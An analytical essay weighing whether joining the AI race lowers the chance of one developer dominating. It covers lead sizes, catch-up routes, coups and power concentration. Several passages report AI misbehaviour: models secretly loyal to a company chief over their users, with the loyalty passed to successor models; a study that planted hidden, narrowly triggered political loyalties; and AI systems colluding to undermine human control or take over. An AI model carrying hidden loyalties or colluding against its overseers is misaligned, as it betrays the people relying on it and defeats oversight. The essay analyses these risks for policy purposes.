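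Davidson concludes that progress after full automation "could go either way", and expects it to be two to three times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating. At that speed, a three-month lead becomes a gap of between 3 and 6. That would be a serious advantage, but it probably wouldn't leave everyone else helpless. A gap in the hundreds requires progress to keep accelerating, and the public evidence neither shows that happening nor rules it out. This uncertainty is enough for the argument for racing, because its second premise is only that dominance is a serious possibility.

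### How far apart are developers now?

The ranking of the leading developers changes more than the gap between them. According to Cotra, that gap had stayed at a few months for about two years as of June. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the top two models on Epoch's index are Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Outsiders have better figures for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. These lags show no clear trend. Between releases, the lag grows by a day each day, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's had reached 93 days by December.

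Using METR's data, Mozilla, which favours open models, estimated that they lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, close to Epoch's average of about four. It estimated that closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. But open models were improving faster. The length of task they could handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

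For more than two years, leading open models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly two to six months. This is evidence against the idea that a leader naturally pulls away. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does the research, because the same lag in months would then mean a larger gap in capability. The figures also cover only released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

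### How followers catch up

Followers get much of what they need from the leader, and published ideas are the easiest to take. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also described how it had trained the model to reason, so any competitor could use the same method. Epoch had this problem in its own test, which relied on a technique that models were not supposed to have seen. By the time Owen and Bye finished writing, new models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed signs of having learned the technique from their training data.

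Staff carry unpublished knowledge with them when they change employers. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, was competing with OpenAI for first place within a few years. California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. It needs no inside knowledge and can collect the outputs through ordinary paid accounts. The leader can forbid this in its terms and close suspicious accounts, but with millions of customers, it will have trouble telling which of them are copying. Distillation mostly helps a follower approach the model it copies and does little to help it build the next one.

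Theft would erase a lead even faster, because a model's weights are a file and a thief who copied those of the leader's best model would catch up that day. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and the leader's staff would already be working on its successor.

Chips limit all these methods, since an idea or a stolen model is of little use without computing power. A leader can extend its lead because better models earn more money, which buys more chips. Todd describes this cycle in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and finds that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold during part of 2026. But Anthropic, which had started behind, grew fastest, with revenue rising about tenfold a year while OpenAI's rose three- to fourfold. Todd adds that fierce competition from open models probably keeps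 prices below what AI is worth to customers, which leaves any leader less to spend on chips.

The gap becomes enormous when one developer speeds up alone, but followers can also use AI in their own research, including AI they buy from the leader. The worked example left this out and kept the follower at normal speed until it reached the threshold. Suppose instead that the leader moves at ten times normal speed and the follower at five. The follower then covers its remaining three months' worth of progress in eighteen days, while the leader makes six months' worth, and the gap is 3.2 instead of 320.

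A leading developer that wanted to be the only one at the frontier would share less. It could stop publishing, as Sutskever proposed for OpenAI in 2016. It could also keep its best models for its own use, as Cotra warns, and rivals could then neither buy access to them nor distil them. Some of this secrecy already exists. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". These redactions can serve both safety and profit by slowing rivals' progress.

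Unreleased models also make a growing lead hard to see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the scores of internal models rule out the view that Anthropic's progress has been steady apart from a single jump with its Mythos model, though someone looking only at the company's public models could reach that view.

A company that withholds its best model gives up revenue, and with it some of the chips it could have bought. A leader is more likely to accept that loss if it expects the model to speed up its own research dramatically. Followers would then lose access to the leader's best work just when the gap was widening fastest.

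### From the best model to power over governments

A company whose AI was hundreds of times more capable than anyone else's would still have its offices and data centres in a country with police, courts and an army. The government could tax it, raid it or cut off its electricity. In June, Cotra described two ways a company might escape this control.

In one scenario, the government comes to depend on a single company for protection against other AI because only that company's systems are good enough. Those systems secretly obey the company or its chief executive instead of the officials who use them. Cotra compares the result to a government staffed by foreign double agents. But if the government can buy nearly equal systems from a second company, it can refuse to depend on the first and can use one company's AI to inspect the other's. It would probably have that choice with a gap of 1.8,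 but might not with a gap of 320.

In the other, the company keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to speed up research could pack a century of technological progress into a few years. The dangers they list include new weapons of mass destruction and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. After designing a weapon, however, the company would still have to obtain materials, build it and test it without the government noticing and stepping in.

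A government may find it difficult to notice that a developer is pulling ahead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. If a company and the outside experts it invited in can differ about that, a government relying on published information could easily be months late. Once it did notice, it might take over the company, and dominance would then belong to whoever controlled the government. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

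Both routes also require AI that reliably does what the company wants, since a misaligned system would gain the power for itself. They also need far more capable AI than exists today. Hong reports that Epoch tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

Finally, the leader would have to act in time. If the lag stays at three months, a follower will have the leader's current capabilities three months from now. Whether that protects the follower depends on what defence requires. A country with a few hundred nuclear warheads can deter one with several thousand, because a few hundred can do unbearable damage. If defence with AI is similar, a leader has to seize power before its rivals reach some fixed level of capability, and after that even an enormous lead would help it little. If defence instead requires AI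 about as good as the attacker's, as in Cotra's comparison with police cars, rivals that stay three months behind could remain vulnerable for as long as the leader keeps accelerating.

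## Would one dominant developer be worse than several?

The argument for racing depends on the claim that one developer too far ahead for anyone to check would be worse than several who can check one another. That claim is probably right if AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them want. If they might not, it is much less clear, and some dangers that people associate with a monopoly would exist with ten developers too.

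### How AI could help a small group seize power

The most serious objection to a single dominant developer is that its AI could carry out a coup. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare this with the better-known risk of AI takeover. In a takeover, misaligned, power-seeking superhuman AI seizes power for itself, whereas in an AI-enabled coup it seizes power for a small group that controls it. Davidson considers the two risks comparable in importance but coups far more neglected. The work is mainly about taking over a country, but someone who wanted to control the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country led in superhuman AI.

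Coups have always needed many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can stall. According to *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on LessWrong, scholars therefore model coups as coordination games, in which each officer's decision depends on what the others seem likely to do. Democracies prevent coups largely through legitimacy, professional norms and vetoes spread over many offices. These safeguards all assume that a plotter needs a lot of human help, which would no longer be true if AI systems could fight and run ministries.

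Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

- **AI that is loyal to an institution's leader.** A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the president personally. This could happen quite openly, since armies and companies normally do follow their leaders' orders. The danger is that nobody is left to refuse an illegal one.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside a developer could train its AI to appear loyal to customers and the law while really serving that person. If the AI then helps to build its successor, it can pass the loyalty on.
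- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep for themselves the AI that is best at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Everyone else would have to defend themselves with something worse.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a scenario that combines the last two. The company has solved alignment, but its internal checks are too opaque for anyone to verify what the AI is loyal to. The chief executive uses highly capable, unmonitored AI assistants to get past the company's security and plant a personal loyalty in successive generations of models. Once widely used, these models help the chief executive manipulate public opinion and eliminate competitors through government-ordered mergers. The scenario doesn't establish how likely such a coup is. It begins with several companies, but they don't prevent the coup because the government is persuaded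 to merge them.

Of these risk factors, competition would help most with exclusive access, because a rival with nearly equal AI could sell it to the people under threat. It would do little about a president who wants obedient AI soldiers, because several companies might compete to supply them.

Secret loyalties fall somewhere in between. A rival's engineers have the skill to find one and a commercial reason to expose it, but they may not have the access. Lamerton trained small models to encourage extreme, harmful actions in favour of one politician, only in certain narrow circumstances. The loyalty was hard to find by questioning the models, but monitoring the training data revealed it. A competitor can question a model but doesn't normally see its training data. So a second developer is most useful here if a government can demand the data and hire that developer's experts to examine it.

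### Pluralism and permanent rule

A dominant developer could do great damage without a coup, and elections might carry on as before. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that power is still fairly spread out today, despite huge inequality. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how a handful of people could gain control of the political decisions that matter by shaping the information people see and the ideologies they adopt.

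One harm of having a single dominant developer is that humanity would try fewer ways of living. With many centres of power, countries and communities can experiment and learn from one another's mistakes. A single developer that controlled the most capable AI could decide which of these experiments the AI helped. Even a well-meaning developer might be wrong about something important, and nobody would be in a position to prove it.

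Human dictatorships end because dictators grow old, their allies turn on them, or neighbouring countries outdo them. Bostrom worried that a bad singleton, a single power governing the whole world, would have no neighbours. AI could remove the other two limits, since a loyal AI police force wouldn't turn on the ruler and could keep enforcing the ruler's instructions after the ruler died. A small chance of such a regime therefore matters more than the same chance of an ordinary dictatorship, which people may hope to outlive.

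### How likely is it?

Few people have estimated how likely the danger is, so nonplus's 23% is useful even though it is based on gut estimates. The ranges are wide, so the figure means roughly that the danger is likely enough to worry about, and it is not very different from 15% or 30%.

The 23% estimate assumes that alignment succeeds. For someone who gives alignment a 60% chance of success, the probability falls to about 14% (0.6 × 23%). Much of the 40% chance that alignment fails goes to outcomes in which AI systems, and no people, are in control.

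The 8% for routes that involve only the head of an AI company matters more for the argument about racing. Even if a second company made those routes impossible, 15 of the 23 points would remain, mostly from routes involving heads of government. A second company might reduce some of these too. For example, an elected leader who wants to team up with the leading developer would find it harder if a rival of nearly equal strength were outside the arrangement. But a second company would not reduce the risk from a dictator who already controls every developer in the country.

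The estimate is only 8% because nonplus expects governments to stop companies that become too powerful, so the figure depends heavily on how often they succeed. If it assumes that governments fail one time in five, and they actually fail two times in five, the risk from companies alone would double to 16%. Governments could realistically fail that often, because secret AI research is hard to follow from outside.

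These estimates also come from a small group of people. Forethought, the research organisation that employs Hadshar and published the full report on coups, links to nonplus's post in its newsletter. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* includes a guess that about a dozen people work on the problem full-time. When several of their papers agree, the agreement is closer to one careful opinion than to several independent ones.

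### The case for a single developer

Having just one developer could bring large advantages. With no rival close behind, it could spend a year testing a system before using it. Fewer models would need protection from theft. And if the developer were powerful enough, it could end kinds of competition that harm everybody, such as arms races.

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests mostly on the last of these. In a world of independent powers, each may want peace and still arm itself because it can't trust the others. Bostrom also had in mind a slower process in which groups compete for resources. Over time, the ones that put everything into growth may replace those that keep some back for leisure, art or kindness, even though nobody wanted this. A treaty could prevent it only if every group complied, which is hard to ensure without somebody who can enforce it, as a singleton could.

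The argument for a singleton is a good argument for some kind of world authority, but a much weaker one for letting an AI company become that authority. The benefits depend on the singleton using its power for everyone, and nothing about winning an AI race makes that likely. The winners would have been selected for speed and ambition. If no state could overrule the company, voters would have no way to replace its board, whereas they could replace the government of a democratic world republic.

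Timing is also a problem, because a developer benefits from having no rivals only after it has left them behind. Until then, it may have been in the kind of race that a monopoly is supposed to avoid, and the prize for winning is larger if the winner can dominate everyone. By the time it can safely slow down, it may already be running the system that it should have tested more carefully. A single developer could be unhurried from the beginning only if the others merged with it or agreed to stop.

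### The dangers of several

Having several developers has its own dangers, and their severity depends partly on whether the developers are all in one country. Anthropic and OpenAI can sue each other but will not fight a war, whereas the United States and China might. If either country expected the other to gain a decisive strategic advantage within a few months, it would have a reason to attack the other's data centres or chip supply while it still could. The danger could therefore be greatest when one power seems about to win. A world in which several powers stay roughly level may be fairly stable, as the nuclear powers have been so far.

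With more developers, dangerous technology can also spread from more places. If a model can help people make biological weapons, it does little good for four companies to refuse such requests when a fifth accepts them. The risk of theft clearly grows with the number of developers too. To take an invented figure, suppose that each developer has a 5% chance a year of losing its best model to thieves, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 14% with three developers (1 − 0.95³) and about 40% with ten.

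Some people conclude that the safest world has as few superintelligent systems as possible, all controlled by governments strong enough to stop anyone else from building one. For this to work, the restrictions would have to cover open models too. As long as capable open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, cutting the number of closed developers from three to one would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only that long.

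Several AI systems might also cooperate against the people relying on them, as in Cotra's example of the American and Chinese militaries. Cotra expects this because developers are likely to train their systems in similar ways, which could easily give all the systems an incentive to undermine human control. They could cooperate even if they had different goals for what happens afterwards, just as rival political parties may join to bring down a government.

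### Losing power without a takeover

In all of these cases, a person or an AI system seizes power or uses a weapon. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also permanently lose control of their future without anybody trying to take it from them.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people in ways that nobody designed. In the United States, around 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have money, mainly because someone needs their work. A state that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy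 and reasonably content.

If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, workers stop receiving most of the money, and these reasons weaken. Competition would push companies to make the change, because a company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. An AI worker can be copied in minutes, while a person takes years to train, and employing one involves wages, taxes and safety rules. Students and employers who expect AI to take over a profession would stop investing in human skills for it, which would make the profession easier to automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread from one system to another, because companies that profit from automation could use the money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour.

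"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but direct a shrinking part of a booming economy. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford what they need to live. Making each AI system do what its owner wants isn't enough to prevent either outcome, since both could happen even if every owner acts sensibly. The paper concedes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

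*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk that no single agent or defining event causes. It places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs, which a developer mostly can't control.

This counts less against having several developers than it may seem. The competition that drives the process is mainly between the banks, factories and governments that use AI, which would keep competing even if they all bought it from one supplier. According to *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, automation moves power from workers to owners whether or not one developer has a decisive lead. Competition between developers may determine whether the profits go to an AI company, a chipmaker or the businesses that use the models, but the owners of capital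 receive them either way. A single developer could slow the process by refusing to sell, and a true singleton could forbid it. But neither would need human workers any more than ten developers would, so either would have to choose to protect people without being forced to.

The argument also depends on how societies respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. In a democracy, mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress, since people who lost their jobs could still vote. This protection is strongest early on, before the loss of economic power weakens political power.

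### One Western project or several

The fullest comparison of one developer with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note. It considers a proposal to merge all Western work on AGI into a single project, probably with close ties to the American government, and covers racing, power and security.

A single project would have no Western competitors pressuring it to move quickly. Its advantage over several companies could be modest, though, because teams inside the project may race each other and a government could use regulation to restrain racing between companies. Competition can also encourage safety if companies publish safety research to look responsible, or examine each other's systems for faults.

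The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Putting all Western computing power into one project should speed it up and give the United States a larger lead. That could reduce racing, because a country far ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do it more efficiently. The American project could become slow and bureaucratic, or lose the new ideas that competitors produce. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it very hard to pause, even with a large lead.

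Forethought is more confident that a single project would increase the risk of concentrated power. It would have more resources than any one of several projects, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Competition pushes companies to offer better products sooner and at lower prices, which gives other people access to powerful AI. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best AI and could keep it to itself. It would probably also develop closer ties to the government, since the president and the limited number of officials who deal with AI developers would not have to divide their attention among several of them. The project and the government would then be less able to check each other's power.

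Good design could reduce the danger. The law could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and could forbid the project to lobby or buy media companies. But these limits would be policies, which could be reversed. A company with competitors, by contrast, must keep selling good products or fail, whatever its leaders prefer. Forethought has seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power.

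**Security.** One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. It would also be the most valuable target in the world, so it might face earlier and more determined attacks. If it were very large, it could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to keep stolen models away from minor groups than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to go on trying.

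Forethought's strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising AGI development would be good. Its best guess is that centralising would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. It also expects a well-run version of either arrangement, one project or several, to be much better than a badly run version of the other. Forethought rejects the idea that a single project is inevitable, even though training runs are becoming more expensive. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs.

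This comparison doesn't transfer directly to racing. Forethought's single project is one that a government sets up deliberately, with time to write rules for it, and it still faces a rival in China. A company that outran everyone else would have no such rules and no rival, so the worries about power would be stronger, but the benefits of not having to hurry would also be larger once it had won. The comparison also assumes that a working government oversees the several projects. Forethought acknowledges that if regulation of separate companies fails, much of the case against centralising fails too.

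### If misaligned AI is the bigger danger

Almost all arguments against a single developer assume that someone controls the AI. Forethought estimates the chance of doom from misalignment at under 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates, and says this is one reason its conclusion could be wrong. If the chance is higher, safety during development matters more and who holds power matters less.

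Whether extra developers make misalignment more dangerous depends on how well their systems can stop each other. Suppose that each of three developers has a 10% chance of building a system that would try to take over. If one such system is enough to cause a disaster, the risk with three developers is about 27%. If one safe system can always stop the other two, a disaster requires all three to fail, and the risk falls to 0.1%. Both figures assume that the failures are independent. If the developers train their systems so similarly that all three would fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with one developer.

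Competition also affects the 10% itself. Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level to prevent dominance, but objects that this works against preventing AI takeover, because companies in a tighter race have less slack to make their systems safe. Keeping the companies level would also be difficult to do precisely.

A simple calculation shows how much extra risk might be acceptable. Let *m*₁ be the chance of an AI takeover with one developer and *m*₂ the chance with several. If there is no AI takeover, let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the chances that a small group of people seizes lasting power instead. Treat the two disasters as equally bad. Several developers are then better if they give a higher chance of avoiding both, which means

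(1 − *m*₂) × (1 − *h*₂) > (1 − *m*₁) × (1 − *h*₁).

Now suppose that having several developers halves the chance of a human takeover, from 30% to 15%.

| AI takeover risk with one developer | Highest risk at which several are still better | Extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 16 points |
| 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| 50% | 59% | 9 points |
| 80% | 84% | 4 points |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Protection against dictators is valuable only in futures where people still control AI, so the less likely those futures are, the less extra danger it justifies. Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 10% can accept quite a lot of extra danger for the sake of having rival developers, while someone who puts it at 80% can accept almost none.

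The result also depends on how bad a human dictatorship would be compared with an AI takeover. If it is only half as bad, perhaps because most people survive it, the extra risk worth accepting falls from 16 points to 7 in the first row and from 9 to 4 in the third. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so, which would raise the acceptable extra risk. So two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether the world needs a second developer.

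## Does joining the race make dominance less likely?

The effect of joining the race depends mostly on the developer's position. A company that is months behind the leader makes dominance less likely by catching up, while a leader that speeds up makes it more likely. A new company usually changes nothing, because most never get near the frontier. A company can hold all three positions in turn, as Anthropic has. It was a new entrant in 2021, spent several years as a follower, and now has the best public model.

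### A new entrant

People who start an AI company to prevent dominance won't know for years whether it will have any effect. Suppose the chance of dominance without them is 30%. Their company has an 80% chance of never getting close to the frontier, which leaves that figure where it was. It has a 15% chance of ending up just behind the leader, which halves the danger to 15%, and a 5% chance of pulling ahead of everyone, which raises it to 40%. The overall chance of dominance is then

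0.80 × 30% + 0.15 × 15% + 0.05 × 40% = 28.25%.

With these invented numbers, founding the company cuts the danger of dominance by less than two percentage points, even though the danger would halve if the company became a close follower. Any honest case for a new company has to include the large chance that it fails.

Getting close to the frontier has also become expensive. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) named only five contenders for the computing power needed for frontier training in 2026, and estimated that xAI would have to raise $30–35 billion within the year. Metaculus forecasters were a little more hopeful about newcomers. A forecast shown beside the question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (2023), by dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, gave a 45% chance that before 2030 two or three new companies would become leading labs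 within two years of being founded, and a 41% chance that one or none would.

A new company's effect on dominance also depends on where it gets its staff. Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI when it was ahead in language models. In both cases the newcomer weakened the leader before having a product. A newcomer that hired mainly from the second-placed company could instead leave the leader further ahead.

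### A follower keeping close

A follower has a much better case for racing. It already has the researchers, chips and models, so its efforts are far more likely to make a difference. They also directly affect the size of the lead, which matters more the faster the leader's research goes.

Speeding up makes dominance less likely only until the follower catches up. Suppose company B is three months behind company A. If B gains two months, A's lead falls to one. But if B gains six, B leads by three months, and the gap is as large as it was before. A company that raced only to prevent dominance would stop speeding up when it drew level. A may also speed up in response to B. If A gains two months too, its lead returns to three months and both companies reach AGI sooner.

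OpenAI, which now has the second-best model, seems to be reasoning like a follower. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) relays The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which reports on a briefing Altman gave to staff in October. One endgame, which he prefers, is an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another is a single research consortium into which the main companies would merge or pool their work. In the third, one company's AI learns to improve itself, and the company uses its economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on). Altman called the third endgame terrible, but he also reportedly said that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

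Those two statements are consistent, because a regulator or a consortium needs many governments and companies to agree, and until they do, OpenAI can still stay close by itself. But a company that simply wanted to win would also refuse to lose ground.

A second follower reduces the risk of dominance by less than the first, and a third by less again. Suppose each follower has a 70% chance of remaining a close rival to the leader, independently of the others. With one follower, the chance that the leader has no close rival is 30%. With two it is 9%, with three 2.7% and with four 0.8%. The first follower therefore cuts the risk by 70 percentage points and the fourth by about two. In practice, a chip shortage or a government-ordered merger could eliminate several followers at once, so the later ones may reduce the risk by even less than this. Anthropic already has two American rivals and at least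 one Chinese rival within a few months of it. The argument is therefore much stronger for keeping an existing follower in the race than for adding another.

Followers may also be the developers most tempted to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe progress and faster, unsafe progress. In an exploratory analysis, players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

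### A leader pushing further ahead

A leader that slows down makes dominance less likely until it has used up its lead and the next company has begun to build one. If it leads by three months and loses one, it still leads by two, and no other company is closer to dominating. Speeding up makes the leader more likely to dominate, so a company that joined the race to stop another from dominating can become the one most likely to do so.

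Leading developers can reply that they will use their lead to slow down later, as Forethought suggests the United States could do with a larger lead over China. A company with a six-month lead, for example, could pause for five months between human-level AI and superintelligence and remain in front. But this helps only if the company does pause. Until then it holds the kind of lead that people fear, and pausing would mean giving up most of that lead when it is most valuable.

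Some evidence suggests that a leader can hold back. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. But this is his account of his own company, and Anthropic's spending on computing power doesn't suggest much restraint. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its computing spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though some of Anthropic's faster growth may reflect a smaller starting point.

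A leader may also think that its own dominance would be better than a rival's. Perhaps it would be, but that is a reason to prefer one winner over another, and it doesn't make dominance less likely. Every leader can believe this about itself. Amodei, at least, seems uneasy about his company's position. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported his worry that power in the AI industry had become concentrated "overnight" and by accident.

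Influence over other companies is a better reason to lead, but Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. If so, a careful company could keep much of its influence while staying level with its rivals.

The main exception is a developer that wrongly believes it is ahead. Companies keep their newest models private, so the developer with the best public model may be behind. If so, speeding up could reduce the danger. But nobody can ever rule this out, and a company that always assumed it was behind would never slow down.

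### How many frontier developers have there been?

There have long been dozens of projects aiming at AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found at least 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Using better search methods, it also raised the 2017 count to 70, of which 57 were still active in 2020. The total had therefore barely changed in three years, and very few of these projects ever came near the frontier.

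Counting frontier developers takes more judgement, particularly for 2015, when no AI system was general enough to compare with today's.

| Date | At or near the best | Number |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | Google, including DeepMind, with Microsoft and Facebook close in some research | 1 to 3 |
| Mid-2020 | OpenAI, Google | 2 |
| End of 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 3 |
| December 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |

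The range for 2015 reflects disagreement about what to count. Musk saw no counterbalance to Google because it was the only very rich company with a large laboratory openly devoted to AGI. But Microsoft won the best-known image-recognition contest that year, so Google had capable rivals in research, even if their aims differed.

The later counts would be higher under a looser definition. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* tracks five leading developers by computing power from 2023 to 2025, the three in the table plus Meta and xAI. A six-month limit would add at least Moonshot and Amazon in 2026. The Metaculus forecast for the end of 2025 was six, on a question by dschwarz and colleagues.

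The leading developer's advantage did not shrink steadily as the number of developers rose. OpenAI, which was founded to counterbalance Google, released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a year passed before rivals had models that broadly matched it. That was one of the longest leads of the period, though the gap then narrowed again.

Revenue is more concentrated than the number of developers suggests. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to make up most of the frontier market, and that every other company devoted to developing models was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025. This leaves out Google, which has other businesses. Computing power is more spread out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

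### What if OpenAI or Anthropic had never existed?

Without OpenAI, Google would probably have led for longer. It employed Sutskever, had enormous amounts of money and computing power, and in 2017 published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further and says in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* that OpenAI's founding wrecked a plan by Hassabis to reach AGI first and then use Google's lead to make it safe. Kokotajlo was not one of the founders, and he cites emails from Musk's lawsuit, which show what the founders feared but are poor evidence of what Hassabis would have done.

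Google might still have faced serious competition without OpenAI. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a world without DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or any early movement for AI safety. Companies notice later than they really did that bigger models work better, but Google, Microsoft and Chinese firms all eventually fund huge models, with little thought for safety. The essay includes the caveat that "none of this is evidence", and its scenario removes far more than OpenAI, so it can't isolate OpenAI's effect. OpenAI's founding most likely gave Google a strong rival some years earlier than it would otherwise have had one.

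Anthropic's effect on dominance has probably been smaller so far. Google caught up with GPT-4 in early 2024, at about the same time as Anthropic, so OpenAI would have lost its long lead anyway, though it might have kept it longer if Anthropic's founders had stayed there. If Anthropic disappeared today, OpenAI would have the best model and Google would be its only close American rival. In the example with 70% odds, going from two followers to one raises the chance that the leader has no close rival from 9% to 30%. Anthropic may therefore matter more in the next few years than it has so far.

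History provides little evidence on whether joining the race makes dominance less likely. No company could have dominated the world with the AI that existed between 2015 and 2026, so the fact that none did isn't evidence that rivals prevented it. No one can say where OpenAI's staff and money would have gone if it hadn't been founded. Microsoft, for example, might have backed another startup or built up its own laboratory. Even if OpenAI did make dominance less likely, that doesn't show that founding it was a good bet in 2015, because judging by its success overlooks the many newcomers that failed.

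### A rule for deciding

A developer also has to weigh any reduction in the chance of dominance against a higher chance of disaster, which competition might cause by leaving less time for safety. Let *d* be the chance of disaster and *p* the chance of dominance if the world avoids disaster. Give a safe multipolar world a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0, and let *u* be the value of a world that is safe but dominated. The expected value is

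(1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

The first part is the chance of avoiding disaster. The second is the average value of the world if disaster is avoided, which is 1 minus the probability of dominance times the loss from it. Both *d* and *p* describe the whole world, so a developer has to count the risks it causes other companies to take as well as its own.

Suppose joining the race cuts *p* from 0.5 to 0.3 but raises *d* from 0.10 to 0.15. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

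- If *u* is 0.4, staying out gives 0.90 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.630. Joining gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.697, so joining is better.
- If *u* is 0.8, staying out gives 0.90 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.810. Joining gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.799, so staying out is slightly better.

The two choices are equally good when *u* is about 0.74. Someone who expects a dominant power to be a cruel and permanent dictatorship should therefore join the race, while someone who expects it to be fairly decent should stay out.

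A drop in *p* from 0.5 to 0.3 is a big effect for one company, and only a follower could plausibly achieve it. The next table again starts with *d* at 10% and *p* at 0.5, but varies how much racing changes *p*. For each change, it gives the highest chance of disaster at which racing would still be worthwhile.

| Developer | *p* if it races | Highest *d* if *u* = 0.4 | Highest *d* if *u* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
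| Entrant | 0.48 | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Follower | 0.30 | 23.2% | 13.8% |
| Leader | 0.60 | 1.6% | 8.0% |

An entrant can justify racing only if it adds hardly any risk of disaster. To justify its speed, the leader has to show that it reduces that risk, perhaps by being more careful than the company that would otherwise be in front.

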